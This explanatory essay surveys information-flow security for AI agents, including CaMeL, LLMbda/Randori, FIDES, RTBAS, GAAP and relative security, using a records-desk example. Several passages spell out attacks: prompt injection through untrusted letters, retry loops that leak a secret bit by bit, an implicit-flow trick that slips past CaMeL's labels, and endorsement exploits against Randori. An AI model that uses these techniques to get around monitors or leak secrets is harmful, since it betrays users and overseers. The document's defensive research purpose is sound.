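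According to Bay and Askarov, in *Reconciling progress-insensitive noninterference and declassification*, the compromise suits trusted code that won't exploit the gap aggressively, while untrusted code calls for the full requirement. An AI agent mixes the two, because its developers wrote the loop but instructions injected through a letter may determine which calls it makes. *Nonmalleable Progress Leakage* (2025) objects that earlier methods for permitting limited leaks of this sort don't restrict who can influence the leaks, which matters when secrets mix with untrusted input.

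### Twenty lookups

The one-bit limit assumes that the observer sees nothing until the end. Askarov and colleagues describe a program that leaks the whole secret to an observer who sees its output during the run. It counts upwards from 0, publishes each number and loops forever when it reaches the secret, so the last number published is the secret. Three established tools for finding leaks, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, would accept the program because it never publishes anything computed from the secret. Crashing leaks the secret just as looping does, so a monitor that stops the run cleanly is no safer.

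They therefore extend the definition to programs with intermediate outputs. The observer may learn from the fact that another output appeared, but not from its contents. For a deterministic program, all the possible output sequences are then beginnings of one longest sequence. An observer who watches for up to *t* outputs can distinguish at most *t* + 1 places where the program stops.

Suppose the clerk's agent looks up 20 people in closed sections under the record-dependent rule, and posts the result of each lookup before making the next. If the desk ends the run at the first denial, the observer sees between 0 and 20 notices. That gives 21 possible outcomes, or about 4.4 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 21).

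If the desk ends the run only at the second denial, there are 211 possible outcomes. One has no denials. Another 20 have exactly one, because the agent posts "denied" and the observer can see whose lookup failed. The remaining 190 are the 20 × 19 / 2 ways to place the two denials that end a run.

| When the run ends | Notices | Possible outcomes | Bits, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| First denial | one, after all 20 lookups | 2 | 1 |
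| First denial | one per lookup | 21 | 4.4 |
| Second denial | one per lookup | 211 | 7.7 |
| Never | one per lookup | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 | 20 |

Allowing even one denial also breaks the weaker requirement. Two runs with a single denial each, one for Lind and one for Berg, both finish but leave different notices on the board.

These figures are maximums. If each person has a sealed file with probability one half, independently of the others, an agent that stops at the first denial reveals only about two bits on average, because it usually stops within the first few lookups.

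Askarov and colleagues prove that a program meeting their definition cannot leak a secret more efficiently than a brute-force search. To reveal an *N*-bit secret with certainty in one run, it needs at least 2ᴺ − 1 outputs. If all secrets are equally likely, an observer who has seen up to *t* outputs guesses the secret with probability at most (*t* + 1)/2ᴺ. In their experiment, a FlowCaml program leaked a 32-bit number in under six seconds. They estimated that leaking a credit card number would take 18½ days and considered a 128-bit encryption key out of reach.

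This is less reassuring at the records desk, where the secret is a list of separate facts. After one run that stops at the first denial, the observer's chance of guessing all 20 correctly is at most 21 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 50,000. But the run always reveals whether the first person on the list has a sealed file, so an attacker who only wants to know about Lind can put Lind first.

### Starting again

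All these limits apply to a single run. Suppose the third and eleventh people on the list have sealed files, and a program restarts the agent after each denial with the next person. The first run stops after two notices, the second starts with the fourth person and stops after seven, and the third starts with the twelfth and finishes after nine. The observer now knows which of the 20 people have sealed files, even though each run separately satisfied the weaker requirement.

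This can happen without anyone intending it, since software that restarts failed jobs is common, and so are clerks who delete the name that caused the denial and try again. If we count whatever restarts the agent as part of the machine, the denial did not end the run, and the number of possible outcomes is again 2²⁰.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found a loop of this kind in CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues. In CaMeL, one model writes a program to carry out the user's request, without reading untrusted data directly. A second model reads the untrusted data but can only return values, not call tools. An interpreter runs the program and tracks labels. If the program fails, an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter runs the first model again to get another attempt. The new attempt starts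 with clean labels even though it depends on the previous error.

Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so the outcome can reveal one bit about it. One bit per run would matter little, but the loop lets an attacker repeat this until they have the whole secret. CaMeL's designers knew that the loop passed information between attempts, and they censored the error messages to limit it. Garby and colleagues point out that censorship gives no formal guarantee. It also can't hide that an attempt failed, because the request for another attempt reveals it.

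### The branch not taken

The other leak that Garby and colleagues found is inside CaMeL's label tracking. They adapt an example that the computer scientist J. S. Fenton described in 1974. An injected instruction tries to reveal whether a customer's bank balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends an email directly if the balance is high, because the secret balance determines whether the email goes out. The attack uses two variables instead. In outline:

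1. Set *tmp* and *rich* to true, both public.
2. If the balance is above the threshold, set *tmp* to false.
3. If *tmp* is true, set *rich* to false.
4. If *rich* is true, send the email.

| Step | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | *tmp* becomes false and secret | *tmp* stays true and public |
| 3 | skipped, so *rich* stays true and public | *rich* becomes false and public |
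| 4 | the email goes out | no email |

Like ARM's marks on denials, CaMeL's labels miss this implicit flow, because CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the program assigns to it. With either balance, the variable is labeled public at step 4, so the check blocks nothing.

The standard fix is the no-sensitive-upgrade rule, which Garby and colleagues credit to Thomas Austin and Cormac Flanagan. The rule stops the program when code that is running because of a secret is about to change a public variable. Here the program stops at step 2 when the balance is high, so no email goes out in either case.

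The rule doesn't remove the leak entirely, because a program that stops only when the balance is high still reveals one bit to anyone who notices whether it stopped. But the stopped program can't leak another bit, whereas a program under CaMeL could repeat steps 1 to 4 for as many thresholds as the attacker likes. The rule therefore helps only if nothing restarts the program automatically.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL treated untrusted values as trusted once they were inserted into a piece of text. They trace such faults to the lack of a formal definition of CaMeL's label rules, which are in effect defined by its Python code.

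### Conversations with labels

Their alternative is LLMbda, a small programming language for writing agents. It extends the lambda calculus, a minimal language built from functions, with operations on a conversation with a model:

- @*p* sends the prompt *p* and returns the model's reply, which may be code that LLMbda then runs.
- **fork** *e* runs *e* on a copy of the conversation, returns the result and discards the copy.
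- **clear** empties the conversation.
- **assert** *ℓ* *e* stops the run unless the label of *e* may flow to the label *ℓ*.

Every value carries a label, and so does the conversation. Any code the model writes in reply gets the conversation's label. The label of a single conversation can only rise, but a program can get around this with the first three operations. It can fork the conversation, clear the copy and have the model read a stranger's letter there. Only the result comes back, labelled untrusted, and the main conversation stays trusted. CaMeL's design separates a model that plans from a model that reads untrusted data, and here a programmer can write that separation in a line or two.

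The no-sensitive-upgrade rule also applies to the conversation. In one of the paper's examples, a program tells the model that *x* is false. If a secret is true, the program next tells the model that *x* is true. It then asks for the value of *x*. LLMbda stops at the second message because the secret determined whether the program would send it into a public conversation.

When an assertion fails, it returns nothing. The run is stuck, and neither the program nor the model receives a denial. A programmer who wants an answer can test a label instead. The test returns true or false and lets the run continue.

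### A theorem for models that sample

Models' replies are partly random, so Garby and colleagues needed a probabilistic version of termination-insensitive noninterference. For each secret, they take the probability of every final result that the observer can distinguish. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the run gets stuck or never finishes.

Two such distributions are compatible if a third distribution, also adding up to at most 1, gives every result at least as much probability as either of them does. In effect, one could make the two equal just by letting more runs finish. Garby and colleagues obtained this definition from a general method in *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information* (Hunt, Sands and Stucki, 2022).

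In a hypothetical example, an agent ends with notice A in 50% of runs, ends with notice B in 40%, and gets stuck in the other 10%. If Lind has a sealed file, the monitor stops every run that would end with B.

| | Notice A | Notice B | No result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lind has a sealed file | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Lind has no file | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The larger number in each notice column is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B. They add up to 0.9, so the distributions are compatible. If the agent instead ended with A 80% of the time in the first case and with B 80% of the time in the second, the larger numbers would add up to 1.6, so stopping alone could not explain the difference between the cases.

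Garby and colleagues first tried a simpler definition, which required the runs that finish to have the same distribution for every secret, but found it was wrong. In the example, all the finished runs end with A when there is a sealed file, but only 56% (0.5/0.9) do when there isn't. The simpler definition would therefore reject this agent, even though the secret affects only whether the run stops.

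The main theorem about LLMbda is that every program written in it gives compatible distributions for any two inputs that look alike to the observer. The theorem covers programs that run code written by the model and assumes nothing about that code, so it holds even if an attacker chooses the model's replies.

The proof uses a second way of running programs, which skips any part of the computation as soon as its label is too secret for the observer and substitutes a dummy value. Skipping can only make a program finish more often, so every result is at least as probable as in a real run. The second method never uses secrets, so it gives the same distribution for both inputs, and this is the third distribution that the definition requires.

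If both inputs always lead to a finished run, compatible distributions must be identical, and the guarantee is exact noninterference. Otherwise, the difference has a limit. Let *μ* and *ν* be compatible distributions and let div stand for the probability of not finishing. For each result *q*,

|*μ*(*q*) − *ν*(*q*)| = 2 max(*μ*(*q*), *ν*(*q*)) − *μ*(*q*) − *ν*(*q*)

The maximums add up to at most 1, so the differences add up to at most div(*μ*) + div(*ν*). The statistical distance is half the sum of the differences, which gives

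distance ≤ (div(*μ*) + div(*ν*)) / 2

In the example, the distance is 0.2 and the limit is 0.3. If an agent gets stuck in 10% of runs whatever the secret is, the distance is at most 0.1, and an observer guessing between two equally likely secrets is right at most 55% of the time.

But the distance doesn't count the stop as something the observer sees. If the desk always stops when Lind has a sealed file and never stops otherwise, the distance is only 0.5, even though the observer can learn the whole secret from whether the notice appears. The limit is useful when runs rarely get stuck, whatever the secret is, but means little when an attacker can pick a call that the monitor will deny for one secret and allow for the other.

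The theorem also compares only final results. LLMbda treats the outside world as part of the program's data, which Garby and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If an agent posts three notices and then gets stuck, the formal run has no result to compare, but the three notices would still be on a real notice board. There would then be 21 possible outcomes for 20 lookups, rather than the two possible when an agent posts everything at the end.

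Garby and colleagues checked all of this in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. The same Lean code defines the interpreter that calls the model, and they prove that the interpreter's results have the probabilities the theory assigns. The program they analysed is therefore the program they run, which was not the case with CaMeL. The proof still assumes that the model's replies are independent draws from fixed probabilities.

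### An agent that practises first

To find out whether an agent can be useful under such strict rules, Garby and colleagues wrote one called Randori in LLMbda. Like CaMeL, it asks a model to write a program for each task and to try again if the program fails. But in LLMbda, an error caused by untrusted data would make the conversation untrusted, and every later attempt would be untrusted too. Randori therefore tests each program on made-up data, which counts as trusted, and runs it on the real data only after it works. The label checks don't fail during these tests because the data is trusted, so the model never learns from a label denial.

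Randori resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The runs paired each of 16 tasks with each of 9 attacks, and each pair was run three times with each of three models.

Both failures came from the same pair, with GPT-5.2 as the model. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent was using endorsement, which means deliberately treating untrusted data as trusted. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but can't do the user's task.

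The headline figure overstates the importance of the label checks. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed tool calls or file reads that would never appear in a program written for the user's task, so writing the program before reading the data was enough to stop it. The labels mattered in the other 47 pairs. The attacks were designed to cause harmful actions in general, and none tested whether an observer could learn a secret from a run that stopped.

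This table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75% | 65% |
| Randori without endorsement | not reported | 54% |
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 67% | 71% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |

Randori with its checks on did about as well as CaMeL with its checks off, and nearly twice as well as CaMeL with them on. But there were only 16 tasks, so the 95% confidence intervals extend 19 to 27 points in each direction. Randori also enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and part of its advantage comes from endorsement. The results show that an agent can do useful work under a proved guarantee, but they don't rule out that the guarantee reduces how much it can do.

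### What FIDES guarantees

Costa and colleagues chose a weaker guarantee for their own system, FIDES. FIDES keeps the context's label low by storing untrusted or secret results in variables and showing the model only the variables' names. The model can pass a variable to another tool without reading its contents, or ask an isolated second model about them.

Their guarantee is explicit secrecy, which means that the steps a run performed must not themselves carry secret information into public data. Let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on the stored data. If two sets of data *d*₁ and *d*₂ have the same public part, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) must also have the same public part. Because the definition holds the steps fixed, it doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of steps.

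Explicit secrecy misses a leak from the records desk's reporting agent if the agent continues after a denial. If Lind has a sealed file, the agent's steps are a denied lookup and post("denied"). The same steps would put "denied" on the board if he had no file, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy. If he has no file, the agent posts "No file on Lind", and those steps would also have the same public effect if he had a sealed file. Both runs pass, but an observer who reads the board still learns whether Lind has a sealed file.

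Costa and colleagues made this choice knowingly. They argue that noninterference would in practice forbid any call that writes public data after any call that might read secret data. After a single lookup in a closed section, an agent at the desk could never post again. Explicit secrecy has worked in other software, such as the Android tool TaintDroid, and it stops an agent from copying a secret directly into a message.

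FIDES has a second relaxation, for small answers. Its labels can record that a value is only a yes or no, or one item from a short list, and a policy may then let the value through because it carries little information. Garby and colleagues object that nobody looking at a single run can tell a harmless exception from a real leak. Small answers also add up, since 20 yes-or-no answers can reveal 20 bits. Costa and colleagues left this option out of the version they tested.

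Unlike the loop in their formal model, that version also didn't abort at the first forbidden call. When a policy blocked a call, FIDES reported the violation to the model in place of the tool's result, and the model continued. They did this so the agent could recover gracefully, but they didn't measure how many tasks it saved. Under these policies no real attack on AgentDojo succeeded, compared with 21 when the checks were off. But the formal model doesn't include a message that reports a violation, so it has no label for one.

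Microsoft has since released FIDES as an experimental part of its software for building agents. According to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), developers can set FIDES to block a forbidden call or ask a person to approve it. Asking a person gives the agent a way to continue, but the agent can also learn from the reply. If a supervisor at the records desk looks in the drawer before deciding, the approval reveals as much as the record-dependent rule does.

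Microsoft also suggests telling agents about the labels and policies in advance, so that they can plan around calls that the monitor would block. Under the published rule, ending the run after a denial would then lose much less work, because an agent can avoid every denial by first checking the list of closed sections. Planning doesn't help under the record-dependent rule, because the agent can't predict which lookups will end the run without information about who has a sealed file.

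## Deliberate release of what a denial reveals

Some systems have to reveal part of a secret to be useful. Sabelfeld and Sands point out in *Declassification* that even when a password checker rejects a login, it reveals that the attempted password is wrong. Declassification means releasing such information deliberately, under a stated rule.

The records desk could treat its record-dependent rule the same way. If a denial reveals that Lind has a sealed file, the desk could declare that it intends to reveal this. But the declaration is useful only if it also limits what else people can learn.

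### Four parts of a release rule

Sabelfeld and Sands classify release rules by whether they govern what information gets out, who controls its release, where in the system it gets out, or when. The desk could write a rule of each kind.

| The rule limits | Example at the records desk | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| What | The board may reveal whether Lind has a sealed file, and nothing else about the drawer | Who can trigger the release |
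| Who | Only the registrar may decide to reveal that a file exists | How much the registrar reveals |
| Where | Facts about the drawer may reach the board only through the release clerk | What the clerk passes on |
| When | The desk may reveal a sealed file once a court has announced the sealing | How much it reveals after that |

A "what" rule has a simple mathematical form. Let E(d) be the facts that the desk is willing to release when the drawer's contents are d. The system obeys the rule if, for any two drawers d and d′ and the same public inputs,

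if E(d) = E(d′), then the observer sees the same thing in both cases.

If E(d) is the same for every drawer, the desk releases nothing and the condition is ordinary noninterference. If E(d) is the drawer's entire contents, the condition forbids nothing. For the rule in the table, E(d) is the answer to "Does Lind have a sealed file?", so two drawers that differ only in whether they hold a file on Berg must lead to the same notices.

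Limiting only one of the four dimensions of release is risky. Sabelfeld and Sands give the example of a shop that may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number per purchase. If the rule doesn't cover who chooses the digits, an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number.

A permitted release also shouldn't excuse other leaks. If a rule required two runs to look the same unless one of them contained a release, an agent could announce that Lind has a sealed file and then post the rest of the drawer's contents. The condition on E rules this out because it limits everything the observer sees during the run.

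### Release through an intermediary

"Where" rules have their own version of noninterference. The notation u ⇝ v means that u may influence v. At the desk, registrar ⇝ release clerk and release clerk ⇝ observer, but the registrar may not influence the observer directly. The requirement is called intransitive noninterference because u ⇝ v and v ⇝ w together don't imply u ⇝ w.

Goguen and Meseguer's original purge is too strict for this policy. Eggert, van der Meyden and colleagues illustrate the problem in *The Complexity of Intransitive Noninterference* with a small machine that records whether the secret party has ever acted. The observer learns this only after the intermediary acts. In the desk's terms, the observer sees 1 after the commands seal and then release. The purge deletes the registrar's seal, and after release alone the observer sees 0. The machine therefore fails the purge-based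 test, although it does what the policy intends.

Haigh and Young solved this problem in the 1980s by deleting fewer commands. In Rushby's version, the revised purge amounts to reading the sequence backwards while maintaining a set of parties that starts with only the observer. If the issuer of a command is allowed to influence anyone in the set, the purge keeps the command and adds the issuer to the set. Otherwise it deletes the command. The purge deletes only the last command from the sequence seal, release, seal, because no release follows it. The system is secure if the observer always sees the same thing after the full sequence as after the purged one.

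Rushby also adapted unwinding to this definition. Step consistency now has to hold only when two states look alike to both the observer and whoever issues the command. If the release clerk knows different things in the two states, the clerk's command may make the observer see different things. Rushby argued that Haigh and Young's unwinding theorem was wrong, and checked the replacement by computer.

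### An order that nobody knew

The revised purge still lets too much through, as van der Meyden (2008) shows in *On Notions of Causality and Distributed Knowledge*. In a records-desk version of the counterexample, there are two registrars, each with a separate release clerk. Each clerk can learn only about their own registrar's actions. Compare two sequences:

- seal₁, seal₂, release₁, release₂
- seal₂, seal₁, release₁, release₂

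A matching release follows each seal, so the revised purge keeps all four commands in both sequences, in their original order. A machine can therefore pass even if it shows the observer which registrar sealed a file first. The observer then learns an order that the two clerks, its only permitted sources, couldn't work out even by combining everything they know.

Van der Meyden's alternative, TA-security, tracks the most each party could have learned. When a party issues a command, it can pass on only what it was permitted to know at that moment. The two sequences give the observer the same information by this measure, so a machine that reveals the order fails. A stricter definition, TO-security, lets a party pass on only what it has actually observed. This rules out, for example, forwarding an email attachment without opening it.

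For machines with finitely many states, Eggert and colleagues prove that an algorithm can check the revised purge condition and TA-security in polynomial time, but that no algorithm can decide the stricter TO-security in every case. Definitions also disagree about policies that change during a run, as when a user approves a release. *Dynamic Intransitive Noninterference Revisited* (2016) finds that its own definitions and an earlier one based on a purge each accept some systems that the other rejects.

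### The monitor as intermediary

The monitor is already between the drawer and the agent, so it may seem the natural intermediary. The policy would then be drawer ⇝ monitor ⇝ agent ⇝ observer.

Counting each of the monitor's decisions as a command would permit almost anything. Every call goes through the monitor, including every post, so there is always a decision between a seal command and the next notice. The revised purge then keeps every seal that comes before a notice, so it never compares a run in which Lind has a sealed file with one in which he has none. The desk therefore passes under the record-dependent rule, however many people the agent looks up.

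Even the shared-numbers desk would pass, although its notice numbers reveal how many files the registrar has sealed. TA-security doesn't help, because the monitor may have all the information about the drawer and may send it all to the agent. TO-security would catch the leak through the numbers, because the agent hadn't seen a notice's number before posting the notice. But TO-security would still let the agent report a denial it had seen.

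In a footnote to the encryption device example, Rushby says that specifying what the intermediary must do is a separate problem. That problem is fairly well defined for an encryption device, but it is most of the difficulty for a monitor that answers whatever the agent asks.

Separating denials from releases would be better. The monitor could decide every denial from public information, as under the published rule, while a small separate program publishes the facts the registrar has approved. Chinaei suggests something similar for the related problem of raising the trust level of data after checking it. The checker would have to be outside the model's control, and its permissions would be auditable and limited to specific values or transformations.

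### Who chooses the question

Robust declassification, which Sabelfeld and Sands credit to Zdancewic and Myers, limits an attacker's influence over a release. A passive attacker only watches, while an active one can also change the parts of the system they control. If the passive attacker can't tell two secrets apart, the active attacker must not be able to either.

Suppose a checker for a four-digit PIN reveals only whether a guess is right. If all 10,000 PINs are equally likely, one guess reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. But an attacker who can keep guessing needs at most 9,999 guesses to be certain of the PIN. Sabelfeld and Sands point out that an equality test can in principle reveal everything about a secret, though more slowly than releasing it outright. A checker that revealed whether the PIN was higher than the guess would reveal it faster, in at most 14 guesses.

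At the records desk, the answer to a single question can reveal much more. Suppose the agent reports the result of every lookup under the record-dependent rule, and a stranger's letter asks about Lind. An attacker can add a hidden instruction to look up Berg as well.

| Letter | Drawer holds only Lind's file | Drawer holds Lind's and Berg's files |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about Lind | "Lind: denied" | "Lind: denied" |
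| Also has a hidden request about Berg | "Lind: denied", "Berg: no file" | "Lind: denied", "Berg: denied" |

The passive attacker sees the same notice with either drawer, but the active attacker can tell the drawers apart, so the release is not robust. If Berg was equally likely to have a sealed file or not, the second lookup reveals one bit about a person the attacker chose. A rule that lets the desk reveal whether "the person asked about" has a sealed file releases the whole list after enough enquiries, though it may look harmless for one.

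Robustness allows any release that the attacker can't affect, so a desk that published the entire drawer every morning would still be robust. The desk therefore also needs a rule about what it may release.

To make its releases robust, the desk could give answers that depend on the drawer only to calls with a trusted label. A clerk's request about Lind would qualify if the agent had read no letters yet, but a call using a name from a stranger's letter would not. This is a practical problem because the desk's job is to answer letters.

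The clerk could avoid this problem by reading the letter and endorsing only the name in it. Qualified robustness, a weaker requirement, allows this but assumes that an endorsed value could be anything. The clerk should therefore endorse the name only if the desk would accept a release about anyone on the register. Both attacks that got past Randori, the agent written in LLMbda, relied on an endorsement that gave the attacker too much choice.

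A check before the endorsement can narrow that choice. Sabelfeld and Sands mention trusting data only after verifying a digital signature. If the desk endorsed a name only when the person named had signed the letter, attackers who couldn't forge signatures could ask only about themselves.

### Budgets and coarser answers

The desk could also limit how many answers depend on the drawer. With a limit of three, an attacker learns about three people instead of the whole register. But the attacker still chooses which three, and someone who only wants to know about Lind needs one answer.

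The budget also has to cover everything people learn about the secret over time. If it resets with each session, the attacker can get a new budget by starting another session, as with the card digits. A separate budget for each fact can also fail. In the earlier example of a denial with a reference number, the number and the encrypted record reveal the secret only when combined. Sabelfeld and Sands describe a rule that suits this case, which lets a system release either item only if it hasn't released the other.

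Coarser answers reduce what each question reveals. The desk might give only the number of sealed files in a group of people. But an attacker who chooses the groups can ask about one group with Lind and the same group without him, then subtract to find how many sealed files he has.

The desk could prevent this by publishing one total for each closed section on fixed dates, regardless of what anyone asks. Attackers could not then influence the release, and E(d) would be the list of totals. Small sections would still be a problem, because if the register lists only one person in a section, the total shows whether that person has a sealed file.

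### Asking the user

With human approval, a person decides whether to release information instead of the model. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) aims to ask for approval only when necessary. Before each step, a screener estimates which parts of the context the model needs. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses measurements of a model's attention. RTBAS joins the labels of the selected parts and masks everything with a label more restrictive than the result. If the model's next call still breaks the policy, the user must confirm it. A screener mistake can cause a needless request or hide something useful, but it can't let masked data through.

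They tested this on 37 tasks involving private data:

| Method | Needless requests for confirmation | Private data hidden when the system should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm every call | 29.7% | 0% |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 8.1% | 10.8% |
| RTBAS, attention screener | 16.2% | 10.8% |
| Hide all private data, never ask | 0% | 51.4% |

With the language-model screener, the agent completed 40% of the tasks even when the user declined every request, and more when the user approved requests. Many tasks needed a deliberate release. An agent that hid all private data completed only 35%, while one that asked about every call completed up to 91% if the user approved.

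The AgentDojo benchmark had no user to confirm calls, so RTBAS skipped every call that needed confirmation. It stopped every attack that broke its policy. When there were no attacks, its two versions completed 10% and 7.4% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent. The loss was much larger on tasks set in the messaging program Slack, many of which required the agent to act on untrusted websites.

When a user declines a call, RTBAS adds nothing to the context. This hides the denial, but the model can still detect that a result is missing, and that absence has no label. If the user declined because of what the secret was, the model's next response could reveal the secret.

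*An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (Stanley, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents GAAP, which stores the user's decisions about whether a particular recipient, such as an airline, may receive a particular data item, such as a passport number. The model writes a plan in a simple language, and an interpreter tracks which private items each step depends on. If no stored decision covers a disclosure, GAAP prompts the user. It also logs past disclosures, so if the airline later returns the passport number, GAAP can label it again.

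Approving whole items avoids the problem with the PIN checker, because once a recipient may know the whole item, further questions can't reveal more of it than the user has approved. But a user who only wants to prove they are over 18 must approve releasing their date of birth.

When GAAP blocks a call, the plan continues with an error message that has its own label, so a later call that depends on the error also needs permission. According to Stanley and colleagues, this keeps attackers from observing the rejection. But a label can't hide the fact that an expected message never arrived. For example, if a user sends test results to an employer only when they are negative, refusing to send them reveals a positive result.

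None of seven attacks succeeded against GAAP on any of 20 tasks. Two defences that relied on a language model's judgement each let five of the seven succeed on at least some tasks. GAAP completed at most 10% fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, but on two larger benchmarks it cost 2.9 times as much to run and took 6.7 times as long.

Over 100 tasks, storing decisions reduced requests from 3.8 to 1.5 per task. One task needed 7 requests instead of 57. But 80 of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, so stored decisions were probably reused more often than they would be in more varied work.

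With either system, an attacker who controls the agent's calls can influence which requests the user sees. Zhong and colleagues warn that people who face constant requests may start approving them without thinking.

The timing of a request can also leak information. Sabelfeld and Sands discuss a program that marks a harmless step as a release only if the secret is 42. Anyone who can tell whether a release took place then learns whether the secret is 42. If the desk consults a supervisor only when it finds a sealed file, the consultation reveals that the file exists. To prevent this, the desk would have to consult the supervisor about every lookup in a closed section, and the supervisor would have to decide without looking in the drawer.

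### Rules that nobody wrote

One might object that nobody can write release rules for every task an agent may receive. Users give open-ended instructions, and it is hard to predict everything a monitor's answers could reveal. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that supplying the labels and policies will probably burden developers. Mistakes are also easy to make. In one AgentDojo case, RTBAS missed a possible injection because it was in user-written text, which the labels marked as trusted.

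But a desk that uses the record-dependent rule already has an unwritten release policy, which lets anyone who can get the agent to look up a name learn whether the named person has a sealed file. A registrar would be unlikely to approve this policy if someone wrote it down.

The objection is strongest against rules for individual tasks, which GAAP shows aren't always necessary. One decision about an item and a recipient can cover many tasks, and the user makes it only when it is first needed. The desk can also avoid most of the work by basing denials on public information, since a denial that reveals nothing needs no release rule. For answers that depend on the drawer, somebody has to decide who may learn what. Instead of listing these releases individually, a designer could try permitting whatever a reference agent that ignores injected instructions would have revealed.

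## Comparing an agent with one that ignores injected instructions

An agent can violate noninterference even if it reveals only what its owner wants it to reveal. Dongol gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers anyone's emailed meeting request with its owner's free times. A stranger who asks for a meeting learns something about the calendar, which violates noninterference even though sharing free times is the assistant's job. A release rule could permit this, but somebody would have to write such a rule for every task.

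Calling the assistant insecure whenever it obeys an injected instruction would also be too strict. Suppose the assistant sends its user's calendar because an email that isn't a meeting request says "send your calendar". The sender could have learned the same information by sending a genuine meeting request. But if the assistant also has access to a password reset code and an email makes it send that code, the sender learns something that no meeting request would have revealed.

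Dongol's requirement, relative security, lets an agent leak only what a reference agent could also leak. The reference agent has the same plan and monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted content. Relative security accepts the assistant that sends the calendar and rejects the one that sends the code.

The idea comes from research on processors, which save time by running instructions before it is clear whether the program needs them. The Spectre attacks read secrets from the traces these instructions leave behind. *Relative Security* (Derrick, Dongol and colleagues, 2025) requires that a processor that runs instructions early have no leaks beyond those of one that doesn't.

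### What counts as a new leak

Let A(*r*) be the content the attacker sends in run *r*, and let O(*r*) be what the attacker, who is also the observer, sees. Two runs *r*₁ and *r*₂ form a leak if A(*r*₁) = A(*r*₂) but O(*r*₁) ≠ O(*r*₂). The attacker sent the same content in both runs, so the difference must come from the secrets, which include anything in the agent's memory at the start.

An agent is relatively secure if, for each of its leaks, the reference agent has two runs *v*₁ and *v*₂ such that

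- *v*₁ has the same secrets as *r*₁, and *v*₂ has the same secrets as *r*₂,
- A(*v*₁) = A(*v*₂),
- O(*v*₁) ≠ O(*v*₂).

The reference agent must receive the same emails in *v*₁ as in *v*₂, but these can differ from the emails in *r*₁ and *r*₂. The calendar assistant passes because the reference agent can read a genuine meeting request where the real agent reads "send your calendar", and both agents reveal the same difference between two calendars.

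This freedom can make relative security too permissive. Suppose the records desk follows the record-dependent rule, and its plan is to look up whoever a letter names and post the result. For any two different drawers, a letter about someone who has a sealed file in only one of them makes the reference agent post different notices. Relative security therefore allows the real agent to follow an injected instruction to post the names of everyone with a sealed file, although the reference agent reveals information about only one person per letter. Dongol acknowledges this problem with a similar example, where the reference agent reveals only whether a guess at a secret is right, but the real agent sends the whole secret.

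Dongol also defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, in which a fixed rule converts whatever the attacker sends into what the reference agent receives, without using the secrets. At the desk, the rule might convert the malicious letter into a letter about Lind. The reference agent then posts the same notice for two drawers that differ only in Berg's file, so the injection violates the stricter version.

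Both versions permit everything that the plan and the monitor reveal on their own. If the plan is to look up Lind under the record-dependent rule and post the result, the reference agent also reveals whether Lind has a sealed file, so relative security permits this leak through the denial.

A designer who does object can add a "what" rule, which limits the facts the reference agent may disclose. Dongol proves that if the reference agent obeys such a rule and the real agent is relatively secure, the real agent obeys it too. The designer can therefore check the rule without considering injections. Under the published rule, the reference agent's notices don't depend on the sealed files, so for these files and this observer, a relatively secure agent would satisfy noninterference.

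### What a denial returns

A trusted planner writes the plan from the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted. The plan is a list of commands:

| Command | What it does |
|---|---|
| ReadT *x* | reads the next trusted input into the variable *x* |
| ReadU *x* *t* | asks to read untrusted content from the source *t* into *x* |
| Call *x* *t* *g* | calls the tool *t* with arguments that the function *g* computes from memory, and stores the outcome in *x* |
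| Assign *x* *f* | sets *x* to a value that *f* computes from memory |
| IfJump *b* *n*₁ *n*₂ | goes to command *n*₁ if *b* is true and to *n*₂ otherwise |
| NewSession | empties the model's context |

The plan includes the model's legitimate work, such as summarising an email, as one of its functions. The attacker controls how the model departs from the plan. A "parser" determines which content the model treats as an instruction and which call that instruction specifies. An "oracle" determines the steps at which the model follows an instruction. When it does, it makes one extra call before the next planned step, and the call's arguments can include anything in the agent's memory.

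The monitor has a state μ and two functions:

- decide(μ, *t*, *args*) returns "allowed" or "denied", together with the monitor's new state.
- update(μ, *event*) returns the new state after a trusted input, an allowed untrusted read or a new session.

The monitor decides on an untrusted read from the name of the source alone, so its decision can't depend on the content. The agent then receives the following:

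| Request | If allowed | If denied |
|---|---|---|
| Planned call | *x* becomes "ok" | *x* becomes "fail" |
| Untrusted read | the content goes into *x* and the context | the content is lost and *x* becomes "fail" |
| Injected call | nothing | nothing |

Even an allowed call returns no data, because all data arrives through reads. This is enough to describe the desk's plan for Lind, if "ok" means that the lookup went through and found no file:

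1. Call lookup(Lind) and store the outcome in *x*.
2. If *x* is "fail", go to 3. Otherwise go to 5.
3. Post "About Lind: please apply in person".
4. Go to the end.
5. Post "No file on Lind".

The plan reacts to the denial, but the model never reads it because only untrusted content enters the model's context. In an ordinary agent loop, the model would read the denial. A later injected call could include the stored "fail" in its arguments, but the "fail" can't affect when the model obeys injected instructions.

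### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

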